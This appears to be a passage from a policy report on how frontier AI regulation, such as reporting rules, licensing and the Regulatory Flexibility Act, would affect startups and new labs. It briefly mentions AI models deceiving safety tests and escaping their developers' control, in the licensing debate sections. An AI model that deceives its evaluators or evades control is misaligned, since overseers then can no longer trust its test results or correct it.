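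Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured the effect of removing such a barrier by comparing types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lighter class of regulation with similar types that it didn't move. Devices in the strictest class, Class III, generally need clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually only have to show that their device is equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need little more than a registered factory. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which the FDA process cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

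When the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II, the number of completely new firms applying to sell it rose by 600%, from one a decade for a typical device type to about seven. A move from Class II to Class I raised new entry, measured by patents, by 72%, and the price of medical procedures using those devices fell by 32%.

The move to Class II raised applications by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA delays, compared with 50% among the most experienced. Rogers found no correlation between this experience and a firm's size, so unfamiliarity with the regulator is a handicap separate from being small. A new AI lab with a billion dollars can hire people who know the regulator, but it will still be learning the process while incumbents are filing their third or fourth application.

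These results don't show that a new AI approval process would cut entry by a similar proportion. Part of the jump came from products that firms had already developed or were selling in Europe, and introducing a new rule wouldn't cause an equivalent drop. The FDA also chose established devices with relatively good safety records. Serious injuries and deaths didn't rise significantly after moves to Class II, and they fell after moves to Class I, which Rogers attributes partly to firms losing a legal defence against lawsuits. But for moves out of Class III, the share of reports that involved serious harm tended to fall only if the device type had been in use for about 30 years or more. Rogers gives good evidence that approval keeps newcomers out, but much weaker evidence that AI could safely do without it, because frontier AI is far younger than those devices.

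European evidence on delay is consistent with this. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of EU device regulation, notes that until recently, claims about delay and innovation rested largely on firms' own reports. It describes a 2026 economic model in which slow approval uses up part of a device's patent term. In one version of the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at the EU market by about 13%. This estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and AI developers rely much less on patents than device makers do.

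### The startup margin that fell from 13% to −7%

One often-cited finding is that an AI startup's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) falls from 13% to −7% if compliance costs triple. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) credited the finding to Harvard Kennedy School researchers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cited it as research on the possible effects of compliance costs, but did not mention that only the fixed part of those costs had tripled.

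The number comes from *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the Kennedy School Review, a Harvard student journal. It draws on first-hand experience at PerceptIn, a California startup that made self-driving vehicles for short trips. A paper with much of the same material, *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), says PerceptIn fell into a "compliance trap".

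The two margins come from a simulation, and PerceptIn never reported them. The simulated startup has a fixed compliance cost and variable compliance costs equal to 5% of revenue. Tripling the fixed cost lowers its margin by 20 percentage points. Because tripling adds twice the original amount, the fixed cost must have started at 10% of revenue. That makes the startup equivalent to the $20 million firm at the beginning of this section, with its duty rising from $2 million to $6 million. The same increase would lower the $20 billion firm's margin by 0.02 percentage points. The simulation illustrates the F/q formula correctly, but the large drop comes from assuming that fixed compliance costs already take a tenth of the startup's revenue.

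PerceptIn's own costs are more informative, and Kennedy School Review describes three cases:

- In China, which had no testing standards for such vehicles, the company spent $25,000 a month simulating road conditions, or $300,000 over a year. It had budgeted nothing for this.
- A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios. PerceptIn expected the work to take 20 person-days and cost $10,000, but it took 400 person-days and cost $200,000.
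- In Japan it spent more than 24 months and $500,000 on promotion and preparation to win officials' confidence.

The article puts the average compliance cost of a project at $344,000, which is 2.3 times the average spending on research and development. (The three cases average $333,000, so the figure must include something else.)

The European case shows that a small firm can underestimate the cost of a duty twentyfold, and that most of the excess may be engineers' time, which its accounts will record as research. A frontier lab with 43 employees could make the same mistake. But the figures cover only one company and come from people with experience of it. PerceptIn also needed permission to run vehicles on roads in one place after another, while a frontier developer can offer a single model to customers everywhere. For a lab with $1.2 billion, $344,000 is about 0.03% of its money. PerceptIn's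 experience also doesn't show what testing a frontier model would cost.

### Rules that help newcomers

A rule can also raise a newcomer's expected profit. Buyers who can't judge a product for themselves often stay with a supplier they know, and a trustworthy test gives an unknown firm a way to win them over. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared US and EU medical device rules and found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter US tests. In their model, US policy came close to maximizing total surplus, and the EU would have gained from more testing.

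Total surplus can rise even if fewer firms enter, and Grennan and Town recognise that testing also makes entry slower and more expensive. In the cases Rogers studied, entry rose when the FDA eased its requirements, so for those older devices the burden on new firms outweighed any benefit they got from buyers' trust.

An unknown AI lab gains more from passing a test if the test measures something its customers care about. A hospital wants to know whether a model will get a drug dose right. A test of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon won't show that, so passing it may do little for the lab's sales. A check on how securely the lab stores customers' data would probably help more.

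Newcomers can also benefit when another firm goes first. In Stern's data, the first applicant had to educate the regulator, and later applicants used the resulting guidance. If OpenAI and Google were the first to go through a new AI testing regime, smaller labs could start with clear guidance. This would help labs that build similar models, but a lab with an unusual method, such as Flapping Airplanes, might find that the guidance didn't fit and have to start the process from scratch.

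Some small firms support regulation because they expect it to restrain larger rivals. Tracy's *Small Businesses Favor Regulation, But Often Ignored by SBA Office of Advocacy* gives the example of small farmers who opposed the 2026 Farm Bill because they thought it favoured industrial agriculture. Tracy also describes records from a government hotline for complaints about red tape, which show that callers raised the most concerns about government loans, fraud, fake online reviews and general business matters.

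This evidence is thin. Tracy writes for Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, and the group received only part of the hotline's records. Callers who worry more about loans than about rules don't necessarily want more rules. The argument still makes sense in principle. If a dominant AI company could cut its costs by skipping safety work, a rule that made everyone do the work would help a newcomer by protecting it from being undercut, but only if the newcomer had planned to do most of that work anyway.

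### Which findings apply to a dozen firms

A frontier AI law might cover only about a dozen firms, and percentages from larger industries can't predict what would happen to them. Janßen and colleagues could measure a 47.2% fall in new apps because developers launched around 200,000 a quarter before GDPR. If two new labs a year would reach the frontier on average without a rule, and they arrived independently of one another, one or none would arrive in about four years out of ten by chance alone. A regulator that saw a single new lab in the year after its rule began couldn't tell whether the rule had kept another one out.

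Medical devices are a closer match to frontier AI, since a single type of device may attract just one new firm in a decade. But Rogers had to combine many types of device to detect a change, which can't be done for frontier AI because there is only one such industry.

The handicaps that affect each firm individually carry over better to AI. An inexperienced applicant takes longer to learn what a regulator requires, however many rivals it has. Approval takes longer when standards are unclear, and published guidance shortens the wait. Nervous customers may prefer a well-known supplier, which could matter more in AI than it did for websites because the largest AI developers are already household names. The size of each effect in AI is still unknown.

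The finding that small firms carry a light burden applies to frontier AI only if the law exempts small firms. Without an exemption, the relevant US evidence is that large firms gain an advantage from specialist staff. That advantage is modest, at 18% of a compliance cost that averages 1% to 3% of the wage bill, and would rarely determine whether a billion-dollar lab enters the market.

With so few firms, an agency can ask each likely entrant how much money it has, when it expects to release a model, and how many months of delay it could survive. These neolabs have an incentive to exaggerate, but the agency can check their answers against bank balances and hiring plans.

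## Would the Regulatory Flexibility Act protect small AI developers?

The Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA), passed in 1980, makes federal agencies study how their rules affect small businesses, small non-profits and small local governments. A small AI developer can use it to demand a study of a rule's effects, but the agency doesn't have to make the rule lighter.

The opening findings of the Act appear in the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* from the Office of Advocacy, a watchdog for small firms within the Small Business Administration (SBA). There, Congress found that unnecessary regulations create barriers to entry in many industries and discourage people from bringing useful products to market. The duties the Act imposes are narrower than this finding because they concern only small entities, and a newcomer can be too large to count as one.

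### When an agency has to do the analysis

The Act covers a federal rule only if the agency has to publish a proposed version and take comments. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *A Guide for Government Agencies* (2010) lists the exceptions to this requirement, which include rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function and rules for which the agency has good cause to skip the comment stage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2021) cites an official study that found that more than a third of final rules from 2003 to 2010 appeared without a proposed version. An agency that classed a frontier AI rule as a military matter might not have to analyze its effects on small developers. The Act binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't help a lab that objects to a state law or an act of Congress.

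If the Act applies, the agency asks whether its rule will have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". Under section 605(b), the head of the agency can certify that it won't. The agency then has no duty to analyse the effects, but it must publish the certification with a factual basis. Congress defined neither "significant" nor "substantial", which leaves agencies considerable discretion.

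Both "significant" and "substantial" are hard to apply to frontier AI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) routinely treats a change of more than 3% to 5% of revenue as significant, but that threshold can't be applied to a lab with no revenue. If a rule covers twelve labs, two of them small, those two are all of the small businesses the rule covers but a tiny share of the millions in the country. An agency that wanted to certify that the rule would not affect a substantial number of small businesses would prefer to compare the two labs with the national total.

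Agencies certify rules far more often than they analyse the effects on small entities. Mulligan (2026), in *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens*, used AI to classify the Biden administration's 12,025 final rules. Agencies certified 6,217 of them and considered the effects on small entities in only 577. Many of these rules were routine, so the 419 major rules are a better test. Most of those were expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Agencies certified 204 of the major rules, and in 60 of those cases they left out the number of small entities affected, the typical cost to each, or both.

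Mulligan, the Trump administration's chief counsel for advocacy, was judging the previous administration. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, reached the opposite conclusion in hundreds of reports on agencies' compliance. But even if Mulligan is wrong about which certifications broke the law, the counts show that certifying is the usual way to avoid the analysis.

### What the analysis contains

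An agency that doesn't certify has to publish an initial regulatory flexibility analysis, under section 603, along with the proposed rule. It estimates how many small entities the rule will cover, describes the paperwork and the skills they will need, and identifies federal rules that overlap. It must also describe any significant alternatives that would cost small entities less and still achieve the aims of the statute. The Act suggests four kinds:

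- different requirements or deadlines for small entities
- simpler requirements
- performance standards in place of design standards
- an exemption from all or part of the rule

The condition about the statute's aims matters a great deal for AI safety because exempting a small lab whose model is as dangerous as Google's would defeat the purpose of the rule. The agency can reject such an exemption with a one-paragraph explanation, but it would find it harder to refuse a longer deadline for routine paperwork.

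The agency must publish a final analysis under section 604 with the final rule. In it, the agency responds to comments, including any from the chief counsel for advocacy, and explains why it rejected each significant alternative that would have changed the effect on small entities. After giving these explanations, the agency may still adopt the most burdensome option it considered. The Office of Advocacy's guide states that the Act does not require the least burdensome rule or exemptions.

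An agency can postpone this final analysis for up to 180 days after it publishes the rule, but the rule lapses if the agency misses that deadline. In an emergency, the agency can waive the initial analysis. A regulator that had just learned of a dangerous new AI capability might well waive it.

Three agencies must also consult small firms before they publish the initial analysis: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Each convenes a panel of its own staff, OIRA and the chief counsel. The panel has 60 days to collect advice from representatives of small entities and report. None of the three agencies is an obvious choice to issue a frontier AI rule. The Commerce Department, which has done the most on frontier AI, isn't on the list. Mulligan suggests letting the chief counsel add agencies to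 it.

Since 1996, a small entity harmed by a final rule has been able to sue, usually within a year. A court can review a certification or a final analysis, but a lab can't sue over a poor initial analysis alone. If the agency violated the Act, the court can send the rule back to the agency and suspend enforcement against small entities, unless it finds that continued enforcement is in the public interest. An agency whose rule was meant to prevent a catastrophe would argue that continued enforcement meets that test. Even if the lab wins, the agency can improve its analysis and reissue the same rule.

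### Startups that build on a regulated company's model

The courts have limited the Act to entities that a rule regulates directly. The leading case is Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1985. FERC had allowed electric utilities to charge customers for part of the cost of power plants still under construction. The challengers were wholesale customers of those utilities, as Bork (1985) explained in the court's opinion. FERC had certified the rule under the Act because most of the utilities it regulated were not small, and the court held that FERC didn't need to study the effect on their customers. In 1998 the same court applied this principle to an EPA rule on cars, holding that the agency had to consider only small car makers.

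The Mid-Tex customers had more success arguing that the rule would harm competition. Some of them competed with the utilities in the retail market, and the court sent part of the rule back because FERC had not dealt adequately with the danger that higher wholesale prices would squeeze them out. A court may therefore require an agency to address harm to competition even when the RFA doesn't apply.

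For AI, the Mid-Tex limit leaves out most of the small businesses that a frontier rule could hurt. Suppose a rule led Amazon to withdraw Ergo, its open-weight model, and a startup with twelve employees had built a records tool that ran Ergo on hospitals' own computers. The startup might have to rebuild its product, but the agency wouldn't have to count it, because only Amazon has a duty to comply. (An analysis under Circular A-4 should still include the lost value, though not as a separate burden on small firms.)

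Mulligan argues that agencies should include indirect effects when they have already estimated them elsewhere in the same rule, which would help AI startups. Indirect effects also account for much of Mulligan's estimate that nine wrongly certified rules would have cost small entities $200 billion to $600 billion. Up to $400 billion of this comes from three rules that pushed manufacturers towards electric vehicles, where the small entities affected were businesses that buy vehicles. Under Mid-Tex, an agency may leave those costs out.

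### The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule

One federal proposal aimed at frontier developers has gone through this process. In October 2023 President Biden directed the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to collect information about the most powerful AI models. The department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It covered any US company that planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that virtually no model then in use had reached. It also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

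These companies would have notified the department every quarter. The department would then have sent questions about security, who held the model's weights and the results of any safety tests. The companies would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A lab that trained one large model and then stopped would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. But the proposal didn't require any tests, and nobody would have needed permission to train or release a model.

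The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that comes to:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company

This is about a sixth of one employee's working year. For a lab with 43 staff, like Discovery Loop, it would be 0.4% of the team's time. If there were only five companies, the estimate would be 1,000 hours each, or 1.2% of the team's time.

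The estimate of 333 hours could easily have been too low, because the department reserved the right to ask about other topics. PerceptIn, the self-driving vehicle startup, underestimated the work on one city's risk plan by a factor of 20. The same error would raise the estimate to about 6,700 hours, the work of more than three full-time staff, or nearly 8% of a team of 43.

The department certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, so it prepared no analysis. It reasoned that only "well-resourced technology companies" could cross the thresholds, and that such companies were not small.

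The rule never took effect. Conservative critics had objected that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the military, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction to write the rule, but the department's claimed power to demand the information came from the Act, so a later administration could try again.

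### Can a lab with a billion dollars be "small"?

The department assumed in its certification that anyone who could afford so much computing must be large. Under the law, a small business has to be independently owned, must not dominate its field, and has to fall below the SBA's limit for its industry, which is set in either employees or yearly revenue. The law doesn't measure size by computing power or money in the bank, and money from investors doesn't count as revenue. The department quoted the highest limits for any industry, $47 million and 1,500 employees, but didn't compare any companies with them.

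Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was already a counterexample. A week before the proposal appeared, Reuters reported that the lab had raised $1 billion and had ten employees.

Such a lab could also afford to cross the threshold. Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, runs at 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. On these rough assumptions, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would pay for eight such runs.

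The lab's industry code, which is based on its main activity, helps determine whether it is legally small. The department chose code 518, for computing infrastructure and data processing, which suits a cloud company better than a research lab. The table applies the SBA's limits of March 2023 to a lab with 43 employees, no customers and $1.2 billion in the bank earning 4% interest.

| Industry | Limit for a small business | Would the lab be small? |
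|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure and data processing | $40 million revenue | No, because interest comes to $48 million |
| Software publishing | $47 million revenue | No, by $1 million |
| Research in engineering and physical or life sciences | 1,000 employees | Yes |

The SBA counts interest as revenue, so a lab with no customers can earn enough interest on its cash to be too large to count as a small business. Once it had spent a few hundred million dollars on chips, it would earn less interest and could qualify as small under all three industry codes. The research code is the most natural fit for a lab with no product, and the lab would qualify as small under it from the start.

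The SBA also averages revenue over five years, which favours firms that grow quickly. A software publisher with no revenue for three years, then $20 million, then $200 million, averages $44 million and still counts as small. The monetary limits may have risen since 2023. The SBA Office of Advocacy held a roundtable on them in September 2025.

Whether a lab counts as small could also depend on who owns it. The SBA adds a firm's revenue and employees to those of any company that controls it, and to those of other companies under the same control. A lab that Google controlled would not be small, however few people worked there. If a venture-backed lab's founders keep a majority of the votes, their investors' other companies normally don't count toward its size. But if several investors hold large stakes of similar size and nobody holds a majority, the SBA presumes that each of them has control,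 unless the firm can show otherwise. The SBA could therefore classify two labs with the same staff and funding differently because of their shareholder agreements.

A lab with a billion dollars can therefore be legally small and still cross a frontier threshold. An agency that repeated the 2024 certification today would be wrong to assume that no covered company is small. Its conclusion might still hold, because 333 hours of paperwork is not a significant burden for a lab with that much money. But making the same assumption about a licence that delayed a model for six months would be harmful, because the agency would skip the analysis in which a small lab could have explained how the delay would harm it.

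### Universities and non-profit labs

The Act treats non-profits more generously than businesses, at least on paper. It defines a "small organization" as any non-profit that is independently owned and operated and not dominant in its field, with no limit on revenue, staff or endowment. A private university with billions of dollars could qualify, since no university dominates frontier AI, and so could a non-profit lab with rich donors.

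Public universities are in a weaker position. The Act's third category covers local governments, such as towns and school districts, with fewer than 50,000 people, but not state governments. The University of Texas at Austin, which says it has the most computing power in academia, would probably not qualify as a small entity.

In the 2024 proposal, the department defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres and repeated the Act's definition of a small organization, but it discussed only technology companies. This did no harm at the time, because no university was near the threshold. Reaching it is now more feasible. If each of the 5,000 chips at Texas does the work of five H100s, the whole machine could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months, on the same assumptions as before. A university is unlikely to try, because nobody else could use the machine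 during that time, but a non-profit with a large donation could rent the chips it needed.

### What the Office of Advocacy has done on AI

The Office of Advocacy is the body most likely to speak up for a small lab. If an agency proposed a frontier AI rule, the office's chief counsel could comment on it, and the agency would have to respond in any final regulatory flexibility analysis. The chief counsel could also support a lab's lawsuit as a friend of the court.

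So far, the SBA Office of Advocacy's work on AI has mostly concerned small businesses that use AI. In September 2025 it published research on how quickly small businesses are adopting AI, announced in *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025).

The SBA Office of Advocacy held a Small Entity Artificial Intelligence Executive Order Roundtable on 5 February 2026, but lists only its title and date. The order was probably President Trump's of 11 December 2025, which seeks to replace differing state AI laws with a light national standard. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order aims to cut compliance costs, especially for startups, and led the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state laws in court. The campaign against state laws could help a small lab more than the RFA, which doesn't apply to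 those laws.

The Office also held a roundtable on AI in clinical care and sent HHS its comments in February 2026. Some of what it heard suggests that lighter rules for developers can leave small customers with more work. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (2026) noted that the lack of FDA review for certain AI tools may speed up innovation but leaves doctors and hospitals to judge whether a tool is safe. It also reported that inconsistent guidance, contracts and other administrative hurdles fall hardest on smaller hospitals. Under Mid-Tex, an agency writing a testing rule for AI developers could ignore any savings to those hospitals, just as it could ignore the costs to startups.

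## Whom would a licensing requirement keep out?

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required frontier developers to answer questions, but they could still have trained and released any model they chose. Under a licensing requirement, the government would decide which models they could train and release.

A licensing requirement would be most likely to keep out startups that can't afford to wait for a decision and open-weight developers, whose models nobody can recall after release. Large incumbents would also have to apply, but they have other models to sell while they wait.

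### What a licence costs

Applying is usually the cheapest part of getting a license. A developer also has to write up its safety work, run whatever tests the agency requires and pay lawyers. Most of these costs are fixed, and a well-funded lab could easily pay them.

Delay costs more. If approval takes 90 days and a startup spends $10 million a month on staff and chips, it will spend $30 million between finishing its model and earning anything from it. That money isn't all wasted, because the researchers can start on the next model while they wait. But a startup that had $60 million when it finished would have spent half of it, and its model would be three months closer to being out of date. A lab with an unusual method might wait longer, as the first makers of new kinds of medical devices did.

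An incumbent keeps selling its existing models during those 90 days. It may lose more money than the startup does, but it would survive. For example, if a new model would add 10% to yearly sales of $40 billion, the delay would cost the incumbent about $1 billion in sales.

In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Anthropic had older models to sell, and five months later it went public in what The Straits Times called a record-breaking debut (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). A startup with a single model would have had nothing to sell for those twenty days.

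The risk of refusal can deter a startup that could afford both the application and the wait. Suppose a model costs $300 million to develop and the startup expects to earn $400 million from it, before subtracting that cost. Without a licence requirement it expects to come out $100 million ahead. With a 30% chance of refusal:

expected profit = 0.7 × $400 million − $300 million = −$20 million

The startup stays out, as it would at any chance of refusal above 25%. An incumbent that submits several models a year can absorb the loss from one refusal, but a startup usually has only one model to submit.

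An agency could try to soften this by deciding before training instead of before release, but that would save only a small part of the startup's budget. If the final training run takes a tenth of the budget, the same share it took of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, a refusal just before that run saves $30 million out of $300 million, and the startup's expected loss shrinks only from $20 million to $11 million. To save most of the money, the agency would have to decide before the experiments began, when there would be no model to examine.

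These calculations assume that the startup knows its odds of getting a licence. With a new licence nobody would, because the agency would have no record of past decisions. Investors tend to respond to such uncertainty by asking for a larger share of the company or by waiting until the licence is granted. Waiting is a serious problem for a lab that needs their money to build the model it has to submit. Google can pay for its applications with advertising revenue and doesn't have to persuade an outside investor that they will succeed.

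A deadline for the agency would reduce the delay and the uncertainty, at some cost to safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework in which a federal testing centre must evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre can't block a model, and the developer may release it if the centre misses its deadline. The institute objected that the requirement would therefore have force only if the centre had enough staff to keep up with every release. The deadline would still help a startup, because it would know the longest it could have to wait.

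### Open-weight developers and academic labs

A licensor that has approved a closed model can later order the developer to withdraw it, block certain users or add a safeguard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this in June 2026 when he called for the government to have dangerous releases "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights keep them. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

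A licensor has to judge an open-weight model by the worst thing anyone might later do with it. A cautious official might refuse every open-weight model above the threshold, since approving a dangerous one could not be undone and few people would blame the official for refusing a safe one. A large company such as Amazon would face the same refusal as a smaller one such as Mistral.

Whether open-weight developers need a licence depends on how the law defines the frontier. If the term always means the best models of the day, these developers might never need one, because the best open-weight model for cybersecurity work trails the best closed models by six to seven months. If the law sets a fixed level of capability, open-weight models would reach it roughly half a year after closed ones. By then the agency would have had six months to see how people used closed models with similar abilities,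 and that experience could support approving a licence as easily as refusing one.

Chinese developers could still publish their models if the US refused them a licence, and American firms could still download Kimi or GLM unless the law also banned their use. A strict licensing requirement might therefore remove American open-weight competitors and leave the Chinese ones.

Few academic labs have enough computing power to need a licence for training a frontier model. Academics would be more burdened by a law that also covered people who modify frontier models. A researcher who retrained a large open-weight model might then need permission, with no revenue from the work to help pay for the application. A 90-day wait for a decision would use up about an eighth of a two-year grant.

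Some safety research would be awkward to license. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to test whether their methods detect the deception. A licensor who looked only at how the model behaved would have good reason to refuse the license.

### What the current proposals would do

Amodei published a plan for frontier AI legislation on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter article, explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

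1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers whom they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's, as examiners do in banks.
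4. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative critique, objects to the same power. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Such a process would help investors, though probably not until the agency had published its thresholds and decided a few cases.

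The capability threshold in the fifth principle is harder on newcomers than the limit Amodei floated in September on the computing power that labs use for research on new capabilities. That limit would bind the labs with the most chips, while the threshold binds any lab that reaches it, including one like Flapping Airplanes that hopes to get there with far fewer. Amodei prefers the threshold because it rewards a lab for making its models safer. That is a good safety reason, but the threshold also suits Amodei's company, which already has more than a million H100-equivalents.

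The waiting period could instead constrain the leader more than entrants. It limits how a developer uses its new model in research, but the developer can still sell the model if the other rules allow. A startup that hasn't reached the frontier has no such model to hold back and can keep using whatever is on the market to speed up its own work. Amodei notes that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a modest delay could matter to whichever lab is ahead.

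The leader would lose much less than 90 days, though, because it could keep using its previous model. Suppose that model lets researchers work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one lets them work twice as fast. After 90 days with the older model, they would be about nine days behind where the new one would have put them. The loss would be greater if each new model did far more of the research than the last, which is the situation Amodei wants to slow down.

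A bill would also have to define "significantly more capable". If a new model is compared with every other lab's models, only a leader would ever have to wait. If it is compared with the developer's own previous model, a startup that had just reached the frontier and was improving quickly might have to wait after each new model.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A newcomer could then need more than one approval. If two states added their own licences, each taking 90 days and starting only after the previous approval, the cost of the delay would rise from $30 million to $90 million.

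Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

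A ban works like a licence that nobody can get. If incumbents could keep selling their existing models during the pause, they would face no new rivals at the frontier. If Reason is right that the bill would make today's models illegal, incumbents would lose their best products too, so the bill would do little to protect their position.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. They would have to hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request. Developers would have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass its tests to deploy a model, so the bill is closer to a testing mandate than to a licence. But it also tells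 the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing.

The penalty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is at least $1 million a day. That minimum is less than 1% of OpenAI's daily revenue at its August 2026 rate of sales, but a startup with $10 million in the bank would run out of money in ten days. The bill also treats anyone who substantially modifies a covered model as a developer, so it could apply to an academic lab that retrained a large open-weight model and offered the result to others.

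Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will then control both houses but may find the White House unreceptive.

### Would a licence make AI safer?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that the falling cost of building models would make a licensing requirement impossible to enforce against people who ignored it. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, leaving many products reliant on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws. They preferred to strengthen the defences of whatever an attacker might target.

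The argument about enforcement has weakened at the frontier, where training costs have risen since 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs, so an agency could easily find them.

Followers such as Z.ai stay close behind the leaders on far less money and are beyond the reach of a US licence. Refusing a licence to an American lab might therefore keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for only about half a year. That delay could be worth a lot if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses the model had found, and very little if they didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy and a licence may work better together than either would alone.

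The risks have also changed since 2023. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei's plan covers training and internal use because a model can be stolen or escape its developer's control before anyone applies to release it.

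The case for a licence starts from the developer's incentives. A lab that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to release it, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that models spread quickly once released. If the harm is irreversible, a fine afterwards can't undo it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Amodei compares the idea to the inspections that aircraft must pass.

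The Patriot Post replies that governments have studied plane crashes and drug reactions for decades but have no such experience with AI. It quotes Amodei's own warning that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests. This objection is serious because if tests can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, a licence keeps out some newcomers for almost no gain in safety. An agency in that position could refuse every model above a certain level of capability, but that would amount to a ban on those models.

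Compared with a testing mandate, a licence makes the public safer only if a test reveals a danger and the developer would have released the model anyway. Circular A-4's presumption against entry controls would also depend on this, because it would not apply if a licence were indispensable to safety. There is no good estimate of how often developers would release a model after a test revealed a danger. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models without any law requiring it, which suggests that a regulator's power to block releases would matter most for less cautious labs.

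### The theory of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) explained why this might be normal. A rule that keeps out competitors brings a large gain to each of a few firms, so they have good reason to lobby for it. It costs each of millions of customers only a little, so few of them will organise against it. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

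Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states with many farm trucks, and lower in states where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. Both patterns suggest that the limits reflected who had influence as well as what the roads could bear.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a firm would ask for a rule that costs it money, which Stigler's theory doesn't explain. The firm can gain if the rule burdens its rivals more and prices rise enough to compensate.

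Frontier AI has the right conditions for this. Suppose an incumbent with $50 billion in sales pays $100 million a year to hold a licence, and the licence keeps out labs that would have pushed prices down. With the 40% margin and demand elasticity of 1.5 from the earlier deadweight-loss example, the incumbent recovers the $100 million if prices are just 0.5% or so higher than they would have been with those labs in the market. A company's offer to bear a cost is therefore weak evidence that the rule would hurt it.

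### The 2026 dispute

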